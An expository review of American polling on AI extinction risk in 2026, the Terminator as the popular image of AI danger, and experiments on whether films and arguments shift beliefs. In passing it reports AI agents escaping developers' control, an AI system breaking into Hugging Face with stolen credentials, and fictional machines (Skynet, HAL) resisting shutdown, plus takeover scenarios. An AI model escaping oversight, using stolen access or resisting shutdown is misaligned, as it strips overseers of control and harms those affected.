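Jain's title concludes that such voters "don't care", but there are more charitable explanations. The question as he reports it sets no deadline, so a person could expect extinction in 300 years and reasonably put this year's rent first. Others may think that no politician can do anything about it. Many of the 27% may never have considered the matter before the interview, and may have given an answer that they would not act on or even remember. The near-identical percentages fit this last explanation best, because people who had thought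 hard about the question and concluded that extinction was likely would surely put AI among their top issues more often than everyone else.

#### The elections of November 2026

Just before the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, found that the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI among voters' concerns (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). After the elections, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan reported that AI had come last among the things that drove people's votes. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) gives his figure as 1%.

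Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI systems run, had been a major factor for over half of the thousands of voters interviewed for CBS's exit poll. The two results are compatible, because a voter can call several issues major factors but can name only one, such as the price of groceries, when a pollster asks what mattered most.

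CNN's exit poll is not good evidence of how much voters worry about AI, because AI was apparently not among the choices. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) lists the top concerns as the economy (39%), democracy (32%), immigration (14%), health care (8%), foreign policy (4%) and crime (3%), which add up to 100%.

Voters did have a direct say on building data centres for AI. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests about data centres and similar projects. Mills counts 27 measures against data centres that passed and 13 in favour that failed. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who took part in the discussion that Mills reports, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in places that voted for restrictions.

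These votes are weak evidence of worry about extinction. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey that asked 1,000 Americans about data centres and had those who objected explain why in their own words. The environment came up most often, at 28%, followed by noise and other effects on the quality of life at 15%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a large scale. A few of these people may have had extinction in mind, but most of the opposition would exist even if AI could never harm anyone.

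Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in the same discussion that voters felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done. People who feel this way may well say yes when a pollster asks whether AI may threaten human survival, and also when the question is about jobs, electricity bills or surveillance.

### Slower, but ahead of China

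Many people supported slowing AI down before the warnings of 2026. In early April 2023, shortly after the pause letter, 69% of the 20,810 adults in YouGov's first poll supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The question mentioned the technology leaders who signed the letter and their fears, so to test the wording, YouGov's second poll randomly gave each respondent one of three versions. Support was 57% when the question mentioned no arguments, 61% with the original wording, and 60% when it added critics who said the letter overstated the risks. Only about 330 people saw each version, so the differences between versions could be due to chance.

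The original wording produced 69% in one poll and 61% in another within the same month. The second poll had a slightly different population and a different order of questions, and the letter was less recent by then. These differences affected the results more than the arguments in the question did.

In September 2026 Politico found that 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced AI models, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% did not know. The left favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, and the right by only 44% to 40%. Support for a pause appears to have dropped since 2023 while fear increased, but people in 2023 were asked about a smaller commitment, a six-month pause on some kinds of AI.

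A Quinnipiac University poll that offered four options found more support for restraint. Thirty per cent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In CBS's survey, very few people wanted to stop AI completely. The wording again differs, because Quinnipiac asked about a conditional stop to powerful systems only, whereas a complete stop would mean giving up medical discoveries that many respondents hope for.

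Most people in the CBS News survey also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. A country cannot easily slow down and stay ahead of a rival unless it has a large lead or the rival agrees to slow down too. People can want both because pollsters usually ask about them separately. Quinnipiac did mention a drawback in one of its questions, and 86% still supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But a slower industry is an abstract drawback, and the answers don't show how many of the 86% would accept the standards if it meant that China built superintelligence first.

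Support for regulation is also weak evidence of fear of extinction. YouGov (2026) found that 75% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in the spring of 2026, before the summer's alarm. Engagious tested six policies and found that people supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Politicians can therefore win public support for a safety law without first convincing people of the danger.

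### What made worry rise in 2026

The Existential Risk Observatory suspects that awareness rose because of faster AI progress and what it calls the "rogue AI summer", when several incidents of AI agents escaping their developers' control received wide attention. Its figures make this plausible. Awareness grew by 10 points in the eight months to August 2026, or 1.25 points a month. It had grown at that rate only once before, in the four months after ChatGPT's launch. Between April 2023 and December 2025, it grew by less than half a point a month on average.

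But nobody measured awareness between December and August, so the rise could have begun well before the summer. Some worries certainly began to rise earlier. Chapman's respondents put AI among their greatest fears in the spring, and the figure for liberal Democrats in Pew's series had already reached 63% by June. The warnings by Coxon, Christiano and Amodei came in September, so they cannot have affected the Observatory's August figure.

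News about AI risk may have affected the polls that followed it. Politico's interviews began the day after Amodei's essay, when the subject was getting heavy coverage, and in 2023 concern had peaked during similar coverage and then declined. In the October poll, a third of Americans still saw a high risk of extinction, which suggests that much of the worry outlasted the first headlines. There is no spring poll with the same wording for comparison. The closest is YouGov's March figure of 41% for concern about "a technology", which is too vague to serve as a baseline.

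Growing hostility to AI in general does not explain the change very well. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, but YouGov still found 46% in the spring of 2026. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, about the same as in March, before the summer's incidents and the warnings. If people had simply become more hostile to AI, this figure should have risen too. It seems more likely that people learned about one particular danger from the news of 2026. But YouGov's September article describes concerns as rising quickly, so opinion of AI in general may have begun to worsen as well.

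Using AI could have made people either more or less worried about it. In April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age may explain part of this gap, since young people were more worried and are probably over-represented among frequent users. By 2026, Marketplace was reporting the opposite from Chapman's data, with people who use AI a lot worrying about it less. However, Chapman's list is mostly about politics, work and the economy, and someone who finds a chatbot useful at work may well fear it less as a rival but still find its abilities alarming. Growing use is therefore a weak explanation for the rise in 2026.

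Most of these figures describe only Americans. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a similar shift in Britain in the week of the September warnings. None of the polls here covered Asia, Africa or Latin America, where most of the world's people live and where American party politics and the resignation of an Anthropic employee may have had little effect on opinion.

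Like AI Impacts, these pollsters question new people every time, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) returns to the same panel. It interviewed 1,330 Americans in February and March and reached 93% of them again in June and July. The second round ended on 19 July, before most of the summer's news and all of September's. A third round could show who changed their minds after that.

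## How did the Terminator become the picture of AI risk?

When pollsters ask people to name events that could end humanity, some write "robots". Many of them are probably thinking of *The Terminator*, James Cameron's 1984 film in which a machine with a human face hunts a woman through Los Angeles. Editors have illustrated AI stories with that machine for years, which annoys both researchers who fear AI and those who do not. Although the robot gives a misleading picture of the danger, the plot behind it has much in common with the argument that AI poses an existential risk.

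### The film and its ancestors

The killer, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, comes from the year 2029 to prevent the birth of a resistance leader. It serves Skynet, a military computer network that has decided to exterminate humanity. Cameron's sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), gives the backstory, which Kellman and Bahr (2026) retell in *James Cameron tried to warn us*. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic defence from humans. On 29 August it becomes self-aware and attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die. Four more films followed between 2003 and 2019.

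Stories about thinking machines are far older than computers. The Royal Society's 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* traces them back to the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has golden servants with minds of their own. In Greek legend, he also made Talos, a bronze giant that guarded Crete by throwing stones at pirates. These machines served their masters. The classic story of a creation that turns on its maker is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), although its creature is biological.

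Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". Its robots are artificial workers who rebel and destroy the human race. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship, reads the astronauts' lips when they discuss shutting it down, and sets out to kill them.

HAL arguably illustrates the danger better than the Terminator, but it looks like a camera lens with a red light, and Skynet doesn't look like anything. The Royal Society points out that film and television need bodies to show, and that people tend to imagine other intelligent beings in human form. Picture editors also need something to show. New Terminator films came out in 2015 and 2019, when AI was becoming a regular news subject. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Researcher*, which reported a warning by Stuart Russell, opened by mentioning that a Terminator film was about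 to come out, and joked that robot overlords were coming to enslave us.

### How the film compares with the argument

The argument for existential risk is about software, which can be dangerous without a body. BBC News' *Why Terminator*, an article about the release of *Terminator: Dark Fate* in 2019, quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying that the best AI systems of the time could not have controlled the body of a mouse. That was a good reason not to fear killer robots, but the OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had no body and used stolen credentials.

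A common complaint about the film is that its machines hate people, whereas a real system would only have to pursue the wrong goal competently to be dangerous. On a 2021 podcast, the journalist Kelsey Piper ridiculed the idea of robots that develop a "deep loathing for humanity". The pseudonymous blogger skluug replied to this complaint in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022), citing dialogue that explains Skynet's attack without mentioning hatred. In the first film, a character explains that Skynet saw all people as a threat. In the second, the explanation is that Skynet fought back when its operators panicked and tried to shut it down.

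The blogger is right about the script, but Skynet only partly matches instrumental convergence, the idea that a system would resist shutdown in order to carry out its task. Skynet's task is defence, but nobody in the dialogue connects its resistance to that task, and viewers can easily conclude that it simply woke up and wanted to live. HAL fits the idea more closely because it turns on the crew to protect the ship's mission. The Terminator films also make self-awareness the turning point, though instrumental convergence doesn't require it.

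The war that follows is the least realistic part. People with rifles hold out for decades against an enemy that is supposedly far more intelligent than they are. As skluug notes, the machines never do anything particularly clever, probably because there would be no film if humans stood no chance. Nick Bostrom made a similar point in 2002 by asking when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning or a successor. Few people would pay to watch such an ending, though it might be more probable than a heroic victory over robots.

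People might also lose control without a war. In one scenario by Paul Christiano, they hand over more and more decisions to systems optimized for measurable targets, and gradually lose the ability to change course. Russell likewise told Fortson in an interview for *The Times* of London that people would not wake up one morning to find HAL running the world. But not all researchers expect a quiet takeover. After *Vox* published an article arguing that an AI disaster would not look like the Terminator, Christiano explained that his second scenario did include machines taking control of the military.

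Cameron's characters also have an easier problem to solve than governments do. In the sequel, a handful of people persuade Miles Dyson, the engineer whose work will lead to Skynet, to help them blow up his company's laboratory. In 2026 several companies were building frontier AI, and when one engineer quit, the others kept working. Slowing the companies down would take laws, inspections and agreements between rival countries, which are harder to show in an action film.

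The film's most realistic element is the decision to give a military computer authority over weapons. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described a "Terminator conundrum" in which technology might be able to make and carry out life-and-death decisions before people had agreed on rules for it. Kellman and Bahr also describe Lavender, which the Israeli military uses to rate people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The military says that human analysts examine the targets independently. This is an important difference from Skynet, but how much it matters depends on how carefully the analysts check.

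### Editors, sceptics and people who warn

Russell became so tired of the picture that he would not give an interview until the journalist had agreed not to illustrate it with a Terminator. Fortson reported this rule around the time Russell published his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, and admitted that his own newspaper had just illustrated its review of the book with a Terminator.

BBC News found numerous cases in which editors also used stills from the Terminator films to illustrate reports of fairly minor technical advances. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor at Cambridge, said he assumed that such articles were clickbait. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath wanted journalists to show the cubicles of the people who develop AI instead. The BBC journalist conceded that she had a point, but asked readers whether they would have clicked on the article without its photo of a killer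 robot.

The same article shows how sceptics used the film. Edward Grefenstette, a research scientist at Facebook, said "that's not going to happen" about uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, arguing that recent progress consisted of specific skills in controlled settings. Bengio, who had not yet changed his mind about the danger, said that superintelligent systems were very far off and that people should worry more about how humans abuse AI. Both men gave technical reasons, but the film made the worry easier to dismiss, because a reader who laughs at a time-travelling cyborg may feel that the other concerns have been answered too.

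Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to this way of arguing as early as 2007. He wrote that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people immediately mentioned the Terminator, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He called it a fallacy to generalise from fictional evidence, treating an invented plot as though it were a historical case. A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes, while a novelist has to choose one at every turn. Each added detail makes the whole plot less likely, just as each added step in the case for existential risk makes the whole case less likely to hold.

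Yudkowsky argued that neither the plot of The Terminator nor its silliness is evidence about whether AI will attack people. He also thought the film was a harmful starting point for discussion, because it led people to ask who would win the war instead of how a mind might be built and what it might want. By 2018 he was complaining, like Russell, about journalists who insisted on a Terminator picture with every article.

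Some people who warn about AI would rather use the film than apologise for it. The blogger skluug suspects that others deny the likeness mainly because they don't want to sound crazy. The blogger considers this dishonest, and also useless because a speaker who says "it's not like Terminator" and then describes machines that exterminate humanity will only confuse the audience. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who recalled that the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* appeared around the time that asteroid defence was winning political support. Ord doubted that campaigners could repeat this success with other risks. Asteroid defence also gained support from a real event, when astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter.

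#### Cameron's own warnings

James Cameron, the director of the films, now warns about AI too. In July 2023 he told the Canadian broadcaster CTV, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen." According to BGR's *Avatar Director James Cameron's Prediction About AI Is Terrifying*, he was joking, but he then made a serious point. He thought the greatest danger was the use of AI in weapons. Countries would race each other as they had with nuclear arms, and computers might fight too fast for people to step in and calm things down. According to Kellman and Bahr, legend has it that the original film began with a fever dream, so it was probably not intended as a forecast.

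Cameron has repeated the warning since. In a 2024 video he called the Skynet problem "an actual thing". Newser's *James Cameron Warns of 'Terminator-Style Apocalypse'* (2025) reports that he spoke to *Rolling Stone* in August 2025 about the danger of combining AI with weapons. By then he was on the board of Stability AI, which makes image-generating software, and was open to using AI in his own films. He told Corry, in *James Cameron on the future of Terminator franchise*, that he had a deal to develop a new Terminator but was wary of writing it because real AI might make his story obsolete within a year or so.

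Cameron mainly fears that governments will deliberately hand weapons to machines because they distrust each other, while Russell's argument would apply even to a machine built to cure cancer. A military system with the wrong objective could combine both dangers, and Skynet is roughly that.

### What studies of coverage found

The text of the *New York Times* has been more optimistic about AI than pictures in the news might suggest. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) found that the newspaper's optimistic articles about AI outnumbered its pessimistic ones by two or three to one over 30 years. They searched more than 3 million articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They then paid three people to read each of the about 8,000 matching paragraphs, rate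 its attitude to AI and mark which hopes and fears it expressed.

The share of articles about AI that expressed fear of losing control of it was more than three times as high in the last years of the study as in the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program to find the same fear in Reddit comments, and saw a similar trend between 2010 and 2015.

The trend is based on only 231 mentions of losing control in 30 years, fewer than eight a year. To avoid missing any, Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of the three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, 81% of the marked paragraphs expressed it. If the rule worked equally well for loss of control, about 187 of the 231 mentions were genuine. The readers' instructions also gave Skynet as an example of losing control, so a passing reference to the film could have counted as a fear.

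Fast and Horvitz quote a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. These scientists were the sceptical AAAI panel that Horvitz co-chaired. Coverage of AI in general rose sharply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz mention the front-page story about the panel as one possible influence, along with progress in deep learning, but they say the cause is unclear. They also didn't count pictures, so their study can't show how often the many optimistic articles were illustrated with a Terminator.

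A Royal Society report cites an analysis of more than 100,000 sets of film subtitles that found control, or the loss of it, to be a recurring theme in films about AI. The report concludes more broadly that popular stories about AI in the English-speaking West either exaggerate what it will achieve or are melodramatically pessimistic. This conclusion comes from discussions among more than 150 experts at four workshops, not from a systematic review, so it is informed opinion more than measurement. The experts feared that such stories could distort research funding and regulation. Finding out whether films change what audiences believe would take experiments.

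The symbol of AI didn't have to be a killer robot. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society's announcement of the report, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat from Japan. Intelligent machines in Japanese fiction are more often friends or tools.

### Attempts at a better picture

Russell made one of the best-known alternatives to the Terminator, *Slaughterbots*, a short film he released with the Future of Life Institute in 2017. It shows swarms of palm-sized drones that hunt down student protesters and politicians and explode in their faces. In *Reith Lectures*, Russell told Cellan-Jones that he had shown the film to diplomats in Geneva, and that the Russian ambassador sneered that it was science fiction and nobody needed to worry for 25 or 30 years. About three weeks later, by Russell's account, a Turkish manufacturer announced a somewhat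 larger drone of the same kind.

*Slaughterbots* showed a plausible machine instead of the implausible Terminator, but the film is about the misuse of AI rather than loss of control. It is also still violent, and Fortson found it a little ironic that its maker would not allow a picture of the Terminator beside his interviews.

Better Images of AI, a non-profit project that began in 2021, offers editors free pictures of the people, data and hardware behind AI, instead of humanoid robots and glowing brains. The project's pictures suit most AI stories better than a metal skull does. Extinction risk is harder to illustrate, because a data centre would look the same after people lost control of its software.

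Others want new stories as well as new pictures. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* (2019) gives an unusual reason: more varied books and films could influence researchers and also end up in the data AI systems learn from.

Recent campaigners have mostly relied on argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their case on how developers train modern AI. The middle of the book is an invented story about an AI that works through computer networks and people, but they present it as only one way events might go. The 2026 documentary *The AI Doc* centers on interviews with researchers and company leaders.

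### Skynet in 2026

Journalists still invoke the Terminator. In June 2026, *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History* (Roberts, 2026) told Hollywood to pay attention to the message of the 1991 sequel. In July, Kellman and Bahr reported for the Associated Press that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for 22 July, when news of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face alarmed people around the world. On 16 September, a week after Christiano's warning, the Argentine news report *James Cameron, director de Terminator* (Canal 26, 2026) presented Cameron's "I warned you" as new, although it came from his CTV interview three years earlier.

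These examples show that reporters still use the film, but not how common it is among the thousands of AI stories published that year. The way they use it may be changing. In 2019 the BBC asked researchers about the film, and they said AI was nowhere near it. In 2026 Kellman and Bahr began with something an AI system had done and used the film to explain why it frightened people. They also told readers that the Skynet of the films was not at hand. In *Fortune*'s version of their article, the photograph at the top showed Cameron at an anniversary screening, with no robot.

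## Do films, pictures and news stories change what people believe?

People who complain about the Terminator usually make three claims at once: fiction makes people afraid of AI, it makes them afraid of the wrong thing, such as robots with guns, and it makes them dismiss the real argument for existential risk. These claims are hard to reconcile, since someone frightened by a film seems unlikely to dismiss a warning. Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence.

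To test whether fiction makes people fear AI, researchers could randomly assign them to watch either a film about a murderous robot or a comedy, then compare the two groups' fear of AI afterwards and, ideally, again some weeks later. Whether fiction makes people fear the wrong thing is harder to test, because people disagree about what the right thing is. Stuart Russell wants audiences to worry about a competent machine with a badly chosen objective, but someone who studies biased software may think that is also the wrong worry. Researchers would at least have to ask viewers which dangers they fear, not just how afraid they are. To test whether fiction makes people dismiss existential risk, researchers could show half of a group a picture of the Terminator, give everyone the same argument that AI poses an existential risk, and see whether those who saw the picture take the argument less seriously.

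All of these tests are limited by the fact that most people have already seen films about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. An experiment can test the effect of one more film, but it can't show what people would believe if such films did not exist.

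### People who watch more

The easiest method is to ask people what they have watched and what they fear, then check whether the answers are correlated. Two studies of this kind had opposite results.

In an article for the politics site Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe a survey experiment they published in 2018. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, and what they thought of autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets by themselves. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, though Carpenter and Young do not give the size of the difference in the article.

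Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, surveyed 379 older adults and found that those who remembered more film robots were less anxious about robots. According to Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, the participants were 60 to 86 years old and could list up to three films. 160 participants remembered one, 129 two and 90 three. The pattern held even for people who remembered threatening robots, such as the Terminator.

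Neither result proves that films changed anyone's mind. A retired engineer in Sundar's survey might have watched many robot films because she likes machines, so she can easily name three, and she would be happy to have a robot fetch her pills. Her neighbour might dislike gadgets, remember one film and not want a robot in the house. Together they would fit the survey's pattern even though no film had influenced either of them. Similarly, people who follow military news may watch more science fiction and also oppose autonomous weapons because of what they read about real wars. A larger survey would not settle the question, because it would only measure the same correlation more precisely.

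The two surveys also covered different machines, and someone who welcomes a robot that brings water may object to one that fires missiles. Neither team asked about human extinction.

### Changing the label or the wording

Random assignment removes the problem of the engineer and her neighbour, because chance spreads such people evenly between the groups. Young and Carpenter asked a randomly chosen half of their respondents about science fiction before asking about weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half afterwards. They also randomly varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". Neither the order of the questions nor the label made a significant difference to people's answers in the sample as a whole.

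The reminder did seem to increase opposition among the most devoted science fiction viewers. This could be a real effect on people who know the stories well, but it comes from a small part of the sample. If a tenth of the respondents were devoted viewers, only about 50 would have received the reminder. Researchers who look at subgroups after finding no general effect will also sometimes find an effect by chance. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill.

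Carpenter also reported that support for a ban campaign was the same whether the question called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or described it neutrally. But a political scientist who had built on her research wrote in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that support for the weapons rose when the question presented them as more necessary.

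A more recent experiment produced a similar contrast. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed answers from 815 Americans who read seven or eight pages about AI. Most of them read neutral explanations in one of two versions. One version described AI in human terms, saying, for example, that nobody fully understands how language models think and make decisions. The other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind these models. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety tests work and whether it is good for society.

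The human-like wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results are under two hypotheses. The results favoured the hypothesis that the wording had no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including the one on losing control, and were inconclusive on the other. But readers see such wording every day, and a single session can't rule out a slow effect over years.

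A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly worse (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change), and they also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 37). The results were inconclusive on whether their views changed about losing control of AI, the danger that most concerns people who fear extinction.

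The result for society is the most reliable of the three, because participants answered the same question both times. For safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues used different questions before and after, and they compared this group only with its own earlier answers. If the later questions about testing prompted more doubt, confidence would have dropped whatever people had read. A comparison with the readers of the neutral articles, who answered the same questions, would have controlled for this.

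These experiments used words, and none compared an article illustrated with a metal skull with the same article under a photograph of a data centre, so they leave open whether Russell was right to object to the picture. Markus Appel and colleagues came closer to testing fiction itself. They showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a leading role and others a control film, and questioned them at two points. The robot film gave viewers a clearer understanding of humanoid robots, and this was associated with a stronger sense of connection to such robots. This finding concerns familiarity rather than fear, and a sympathetic robot may affect people quite differently from one that hunts them.

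### What people picture

Even if films don't frighten people much, they could still shape how people picture AI. For their 2019 paper *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain and asked how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots and 42% gave a plausible description of computers that think, learn or decide. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*. This is weak evidence of how much films matter, since someone can get the idea that AI means robots from a film without naming it.

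Cave and colleagues then showed people eight short predictions about AI, four hopeful and four fearful, and asked whether they had heard each one before and how they felt about it.

| Prediction, shortened | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| AI replaces people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
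| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| People come to prefer AI's company to each other's | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| People become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The classic film plot, in which computers become more powerful than people, was well known and unpopular, but it worried slightly fewer people than the prospect of AI replacing them or of people preferring AI's company. The description of AI replacing people covered relationships as well as jobs, which Cave and colleagues call an oversight, and this broad wording may have raised concern.

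People can also find a prediction alarming without having heard it before. Only 20% recalled hearing that people might prefer AI's company, yet 51% found the idea concerning, so at least 31% were concerned about something they did not remember from the media or conversation. Some had probably forgotten hearing it, but this is still a reason to doubt that people need films to learn what to fear.

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked more closely at how people use films. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. Fifty mentioned science fiction without being prompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight also brought it up. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

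When Vicsek and Pinter asked students to describe a very bad future with robots and AI, many described uprisings and machine dictatorships, and some just named a film. The students found good futures harder to describe, and their answers tended to involve robots that wash the dishes. Yet few students took the films as forecasts. Only two called science fiction highly realistic, six called it entirely unrealistic, and most thought it exaggerated something true. They typically placed the worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away.

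Vicsek and Pinter conclude that the students paid more attention to dramatic, distant dangers than to nearer problems. The researchers may have encouraged this by asking about robots as well as AI, and about the next 50 to 100 years. Students in the second round, many of whom had used ChatGPT or similar tools, relied less on films and talked more about false information and jobs. Chatbots seem to have changed the students' ideas about AI quickly, which suggests that films had not permanently fixed the public's idea of it.

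### Exposure to the argument itself

Other researchers tested how people respond to the case for existential risk when it is presented directly rather than through fiction. The Existential Risk Observatory ran its first test of this kind in December 2022. Alexia Georgiadis reports in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* that 500 people each read a news article or watched a video about the risk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

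Georgiadis also asked participants to list events that could cause extinction. On average, 40% of them added AI or ranked it higher after seeing the news item. This is weaker evidence of persuasion than the change in their estimates, because people who have just seen a report on AI ending humanity will think of AI when asked what could end humanity. But the study had no comparison group that read about something else, and people who answer the same question twice within an hour can guess which way the researcher expects their answers to move.

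AI Impacts tested ten arguments on the public in 2024 and compared them with a control text. Its *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the arguments, including the standard one that people will build highly capable systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. According to *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, each participant in the main round saw either one of the ten arguments or the control text. The control text claimed to be about a threat to humanity but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

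After reading one of the real arguments, people raised their estimates by only about 1.3 percentage points on average. Across the whole round, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. Participants rated the text about music the third most "compelling" of the 11, so either they did not judge the arguments by how well they supported the conclusion or they took the question to mean something else. The music text did badly at raising estimates, as it should have, but two of the real arguments did worse.

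AI Impacts called this a "small and scrappy poll". About 45 of the 500 people saw each of the 11 texts, so one person moving from 10% to 70% would raise a group's average by 60 ÷ 45 ≈ 1.3 percentage points. The ranking of the arguments is therefore only suggestive, but those about people misusing AI or losing control of ordinary human processes ranked above those about hostile or indifferent machines. In a small earlier round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 of the 40 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them.

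#### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presented the book's case at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports what the audience thought before and after the event.

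About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 across both surveys. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that nobody restrains AI companies, rose from 50% to 70%. That rise exaggerates the event's effect, because participants chose among seven ranges and the median moved from one range (40–60%) to the next (60–80%). The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times.

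Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This is what one would expect if the experts already knew the arguments and the newcomers did not, though ten experts are too few to show much.

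The audience was also unusual. Before anyone spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are probably more willing than most to believe its argument.

Without a control group, nobody can say how much of the change came from the argument itself. Some people may have changed their answers because a room full of worried people had just applauded, or because they wanted to please the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people who answered beforehand had no matching answer afterwards, and the people Soares hadn't convinced may have left sooner.

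| Test | Participants analysed | What they read, saw or heard | Average estimate of the risk | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News items, December 2022 | 500 | One article or video | Rose from 13.5% to 20.3% | None |
| News items, April 2023 | 350 | One article or video | Rose by 4 to 11 points, depending on the item | None |
| Short arguments, 2024 | About 500 | One written argument | Rose by 1.3 points | A text about music |
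| Harvard event, March 2026 | 89 | An hour of talk and discussion | Rose from 50.5% to 56.9% | None |

The smallest change came from the one test with a control text. But those participants also read the least, and a short summary may persuade fewer people than a television report. The four tests show that people can become more worried after hearing the argument, but not that an ordinary member of the public would become much more worried.

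People who raise their estimate of the risk may still not act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which the Centre for Future Generations wrote with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. This fits the polls in which many voters called extinction likely but hardly any treated AI as a top issue.

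### How long it lasts, and who says it

Hardly any studies have gone back to the same people later to see whether their beliefs stayed changed. Georgiadis did not measure how long the effect lasted, and relied on earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. The study by Hou and colleagues took a single session, and the one by Kestin and Soares a single evening. Vael Gates did the longest follow-up, about six months after the 2022 interviews, and half of the AI researchers who replied reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. But these were experts who had discussed the argument with an interviewer, and they were judging their own change of mind. National polls suggest that news has a less lasting effect on the public, since concern about extinction fell after the first wave of coverage in 2023.

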